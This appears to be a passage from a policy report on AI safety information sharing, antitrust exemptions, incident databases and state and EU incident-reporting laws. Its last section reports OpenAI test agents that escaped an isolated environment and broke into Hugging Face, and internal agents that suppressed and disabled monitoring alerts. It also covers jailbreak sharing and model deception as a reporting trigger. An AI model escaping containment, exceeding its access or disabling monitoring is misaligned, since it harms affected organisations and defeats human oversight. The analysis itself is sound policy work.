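The Forum does not publish how much its members share, what each contributes or how much safer anyone has become. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all six share or one supplies nearly everything, as one company did in the US government's indicator service in 2024. They also cannot tell whether members that receive other companies' jailbreaks cut their own testing, the kind of free riding on spending that Gordon and colleagues predicted.

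Contribution counts alone would not show whether members are free riding, because a company that reports few jailbreaks may be withholding them or may have found few. Measuring free riding would require access to each member's internal records, to compare what the member knows with what it shares. Meserole reasonably urges in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that channels put useful signals ahead of volume. Still, the Forum could publish totals for each category, and the share from its largest contributor, without revealing any vulnerability.

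### Excluding firms that withhold

Unlike a public database, a members-only body can punish free riding by expelling a company and no longer sending it information. In a six-member version of Naghizadeh and Liu's simple example, each member gains 1 from every other member that shares and loses 3 by sharing itself, so each gets 2 per period when all share. A member that withholds while the others share gets 5 per period until they catch and expel it, and nothing afterwards. If the next period is worth 90% as much as the present one, withholding is no better than sharing as long as the others have at least a one-in-six chance of catching a withholder in each period.

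Those odds sound achievable, but the example understates how hard expulsion would be. Members would sometimes suspect a company of withholding when it had nothing to report. They would also hesitate to expel one that shared half of what it knew, since they would lose that half. An expelled developer with weaker defences could attract copiers and misusers, which would hurt the remaining members. The Forum's public accounts of the agreement mention no minimum contribution and no penalty for withholding.

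Just Security points out that SpaceXAI, start-ups and smaller developers are all outside the Forum. They can read its published guidance, but they do not get its jailbreak collections or confidential warnings. Small developers probably lose the most, because they have fewer staff to find the same flaws themselves. Admitting them would bring in more information and protect more models, but it would also create more places from which a secret could leak.

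Some companies outside the Forum have joined another group. According to The National (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026. The alliance focuses on cybersecurity and has at least 38 members, including SpaceX and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nvidia cited that month's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Closed AI tools blocked Hugging Face's attempt to investigate because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used an open model instead. An exchange limited to developers does not automatically help the companies that the developers' models might harm.

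### Antitrust risk

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks an agreement among developers to pause work on a dangerous model would be a hard case, because it could look like a deal to restrict output. Exchanging warnings about attacks carries much less legal risk.

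Uncertainty about antitrust law can still discourage sharing. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects a competitor's model may have to wait for a lawyer's approval before contacting the competitor. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The agencies opened an inquiry into possible replacements in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank.

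Two senators and two representatives proposed an exemption in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information or assistance about six kinds of AI security risk, including theft or distillation by hostile countries, help with weapons, and loss of human control over an AI system. Recipients would have to use the information for security and limit its use for anything else. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company that claimed the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security. The government could still ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the risks overall.

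Supporters who advised the bill's sponsors make the case for it in Just Security. They argue that companies need quick answers about proposed collaborations, but official opinions often take months. Guidance from federal agencies also gives no protection against private lawsuits or state law. Google and the health industry's ISAC support the bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

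OpenAI, by contrast, sees no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. Miller, a lawyer, also finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

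The Chamber asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so the answers are a better guide to the bill's provision on delays than to its provision on sharing. I think the case for protecting information sharing is considerably stronger than the case for protecting delays. The bill's protection for sharing excludes price fixing and exchanging price or cost information, much as Gal-Or and Ghose recommended. Sharing could still soften price competition, as it does in their model, but customers can gain even when it does.

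An antitrust exemption would reduce only the legal part of the leakage cost. If antitrust law is the main obstacle, developers will probably start discussing how to counter distillation soon after the exemption passes. But they would still have the same commercial reasons to withhold information about cheap safeguards and embarrassing incidents. Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

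Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In mid-September, Claims Journal gave any AI proposal a slim chance of passing by the end of the year.

### The 2015 law and the planned AI-ISAC

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of cyberattacks and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Whether it covers AI safety information is disputed. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it could protect relevant research shared between developers, but would prefer an explicit rule. Just Security concludes that the law does not cover the current set of AI risks. Coverage probably depends on the type of information. Evidence that someone is breaking into a developer's servers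 fits the law's language well, but a finding that a model can help design a pathogen does not.

Even the existing legal protection could lapse. As of November 23, 2026, the law was still due to expire on December 11, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Legal protection alone is also unlikely to be enough, since most participants left the government's indicator service while the law was in force.

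The US government also plans an ISAC for AI. In his 2025 AI Action Plan, President Donald Trump told the Department of Homeland Security and two other bodies to set it up so that operators of essential services could exchange information about AI-related threats. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was still moving through the government and that he knew of no launch date, Nextgov/FCW reported in *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, later still described the centre as a plan.

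Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had. Meserole, who runs one of those private channels, urged Congress in June to strengthen existing ones instead of building new institutions. He also asked for clear rules on when the public could see information that companies volunteer to the government. An ISAC could reach hospitals, banks and power companies that are outside the Forum. But developers may share less with an ISAC than with each other if they expect regulators to see what they share.

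## AI incident databases and mandatory reporting

Incident databases and reporting laws can bring out information that developers would not volunteer to their rivals. The databases collect past AI failures and harms from public sources, so they do not depend on cooperation from the companies involved. Reporting laws require developers to notify an authority. Neither guarantees that other developers will learn enough to avoid the same failure.

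### Databases built from public reports

The AI Incident Database launched in 2020 and is now run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit reports, which are usually news articles. Editors check them and group those about the same event into one numbered incident. The database covers events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. By 2025 it held more than 1,000 incidents. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses the database for its yearly count, found 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

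The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to scan the world's news, pick out articles about AI failures and group them by event. The monitor separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. Its totals are not comparable with those of the AI Incident Database, whose human editors search a different amount of news and use different criteria for what to count.

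AI incident databases get their reports from journalists, victims and volunteers, so they do not shrink when developers free ride. But a rise in reports may reflect more press coverage as well as more incidents, and news articles rarely explain the technical cause of a failure. Near misses are the biggest gap, because outsiders usually hear of one only if the developer or an employee tells them.

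California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If those figures are right, a database built from public reports could have included at most about a third of the incidents.

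### Aviation's confidential reports

American aviation encourages people to report near misses by offering them confidentiality and limited immunity from penalties. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The immunity excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations. NASA removes names and other identifying details, publishes many of the reports in a searchable database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards.

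The FAA first ran a scheme of this kind itself, in 1975, but concluded that people would be more open with a third party that could not punish them. The system has since received well over a million reports.

An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system would face two difficulties. Pilots report to protect their own licences, but a company also worries about customers, investors and lawsuits. Immunity from a regulator's fine wouldn't address those concerns. Removing names would also hide little, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and rivals could often guess which one a report described. Reports from individual engineers might work better, although their employers would still be easy to identify.

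### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws with the same four triggers. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a frontier AI developer must report any of the following "critical safety incidents":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
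- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- The developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
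- A model uses deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last trigger can cover a near miss.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, meaning those that lead to death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Act has no billion-dollar threshold, but it requires one of these outcomes, so it would not cover a model that deceived its developer and was stopped before it caused any of them.

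| | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine | Route to other developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
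| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours, as in New York | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
| EU | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None specified |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reports due "without undue delay", depending on the harm. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. California and New York fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller frontier developers there must report but face no fine if they don't.

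The states exempt the reports from public-records requests, and EU law requires the authorities to keep reports confidential. But SB 53 offers no immunity in return for a report. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the office that receives reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the attorney general receives them directly. Pilots, by contrast, report to an agency that cannot punish them.

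New York settled its final text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed in July. All three states would accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule if officials designated one. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would instead require developers to give information about advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

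### Why a report is not sharing

In the 2003 model by Gordon and colleagues, a report that stays with an authority does not help other firms. In the earlier example, two firms that would each spend 10 alone spend 6.67 when both share half their information. If a law makes both report everything but the authority passes on only a tenth, the effective sharing ratio is 0.1 and each spends 10/1.1, or 9.09. Voluntary sharing of half would save each firm more than three times as much as this mandate.

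An authority can use a report to respond to an emergency or investigate the developer. California's law lets officials share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention sharing them with other developers. The yearly summaries will arrive late and omit details that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. An incident reported in Illinois in January 2027 might not appear in a summary until January 2029.

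New York's new office may consider further requirements for information after an incident, including plans and protocols for sharing. If the office uses this power, lessons from incidents could reach other developers.

Security specialists seem to want trusted systems for sharing threat information, incident reports and lessons. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, ranked such systems second in importance among priorities for AI security and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

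### Whether reporting pays

A purely self-interested developer reports an incident only if

R < p × (F + H)

where R is what reporting would cost it, p is the chance that the authority discovers an unreported incident, F is the fine and H is the other harm from being caught, such as lost business. With a 10% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine and no other harm, the right-hand side is $100,000. The fine then deters only concealment worth less than that.

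From January 2027, one hidden incident could lead to a first fine in each of the three states. At $1 million each, a 10% chance of paying all three fines would deter concealment worth up to $300,000 to the developer. The EU's maximum is much larger, at $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, and a 10% chance of paying that would deter concealment worth up to $60 million. These are maximum fines, and the actual amounts could be far lower.

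For a large developer, the other harm from being caught, such as lost business, probably matters more than a state fine. If exposure of a cover-up would cost it $50 million in business, the threshold with a single $1 million fine rises from $100,000 to $5.1 million. Employees also make discovery more likely. California and Illinois protect staff whose job is to address critical safety risks if they disclose a violation of the reporting law, such as a failure to report.

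### The incentive not to look

A developer can report only the incidents it notices, and a duty to report can discourage it from looking for them. Suppose monitoring AI agents costs $1 million a year and finds two incidents, each worth $700,000 to the developer to find and fix. The developer then gains $400,000 a year from monitoring. If it must also report each incident, at a cost of $300,000 per report, it loses $200,000 a year by monitoring. If it stops monitoring as a result, the developer itself will know less about its incidents.

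*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) shows why mandatory reporting is hard to enforce well. In their model, firms have little reason to report breaches, so a regulator audits them and fines those with unreported ones. But the regulator cannot tell from an audit whether a firm hid a breach or never noticed it. A fine high enough to stop concealment therefore also punishes firms that never noticed their breaches, while a low fine leaves concealment profitable. Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be difficult to set a fine at which the law does more good than harm, even if reports help the authority reduce other firms' losses.

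The American state laws mostly don't penalize developers for failing to report incidents they don't know about, because the deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. Developers can therefore lower their legal risk by not looking for incidents. To counter this, California requires large developers to publish a framework for how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and can fine them for not following it. But each developer writes its own framework and could commit to little.

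Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. They cover the section of the law on frameworks and public safety reports, but not the section on incident reporting. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran the monitoring it had promised without checking whether the developer reported any incidents it found.

### Evidence from data-breach laws

American states began requiring companies to tell people about stolen personal data in the early 2000s. Because states adopted these laws at different times, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare identity theft before and after adoption in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They used identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and controlled for fixed differences between states and for national trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches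 by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most about 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, so the laws probably reduced total identity theft by no more than about 2%.

The true benefit may be somewhat larger, because people who receive a warning are more likely to notice a theft and report it. Still, this is weak support for the AI laws. Breach letters let people watch their bank accounts or freeze their credit files, and they give companies a reason to avoid the embarrassment of sending them, but a confidential notice to a state agency does neither.

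### Whether reporting discourages sharing

The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad reporting duties may discourage developers from sharing early warnings voluntarily. It argues that a company will rationally limit what it shares if taking part in an exchange could expose it to a reporting duty. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply with such duties, but the argument is plausible.

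A company that has to report an incident anyway has less to lose by sharing it. Suppose a developer would gain $50,000 from sharing an incident, because others would share information in return. It would lose $20,000 because rivals would learn of the incident, and another $40,000 because the news would probably reach regulators, so it doesn't share. Once it has had to report the incident to regulators, it has lost the $40,000 whether or not it shares. Sharing then costs only $20,000 and becomes worthwhile.

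The Forum's argument applies better to a developer that is hiding a reportable incident. If sharing raised its chance of being caught from 10% to 30%, a $1 million fine would add $200,000 to the expected cost. The argument also applies to borderline cases, where a developer has decided that no report is due and does not want others to question that decision. Receiving information could also be risky, because under New York's law, a rival's warning about a developer's own model might give the developer enough reason to believe an incident had occurred to start the 72-hour deadline.

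How a reporting duty affects sharing therefore depends largely on whether developers comply with it. The current state laws are also too narrow to test the Forum's concern, because most of what its members say they exchange, such as jailbreaks, falls well below the four reporting triggers.

The Forum also objects to deadlines that leave no time for analysis. This objection is weak against the state laws, because they require little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and they let developers amend the report later.

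Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, while the NASA system collects voluntary reports of lesser events. This supports the Forum's view that near misses belong in voluntary channels, but it also shows that a reporting duty need not destroy those channels. The combination may work because of the limited immunity.

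### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It notified affected organisations, published a technical report on August 26, and commissioned and published an independent report. Hugging Face gave its own public account and said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

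SB 53 was in force, but the state said the break-in did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's text suggests why, since the break-in caused no known deaths or injuries and no billion-dollar loss, which leaves only the trigger for deceiving the developer. The New York and Illinois laws have the same triggers but had not taken effect. It is unclear whether the EU reporting duty applied, partly because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

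OpenAI had other obligations to California. Attorney General Rob Bonta approved the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta said his office had been involved with the incident from the start.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has already disclosed an embarrassing incident may gain from a wider reporting duty, because its rivals would then bear the same leakage cost. Or OpenAI may simply have concluded that the law was too weak.

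Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. A coalition of attorneys general also demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On November 16, California sued under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public about safety. It also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

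California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The state is also seeking court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits, which could cost OpenAI far more.

The suit is poor evidence that disclosure leads to lawsuits. Hugging Face knew about the break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, and part of California's complaint is that the company disclosed too little. But disclosures can be used as evidence in court. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's early October announcement that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That discovery is closer to SB 53's deception trigger than the break-in was. If OpenAI reported it to the Office of Emergency Services, the report is exempt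 from public-records requests.

Other developers could respond to the suit by disclosing incidents sooner or by keeping fewer records of them. Keeping fewer records would create a different legal risk, since California also accuses OpenAI of failing to monitor its experiments adequately.
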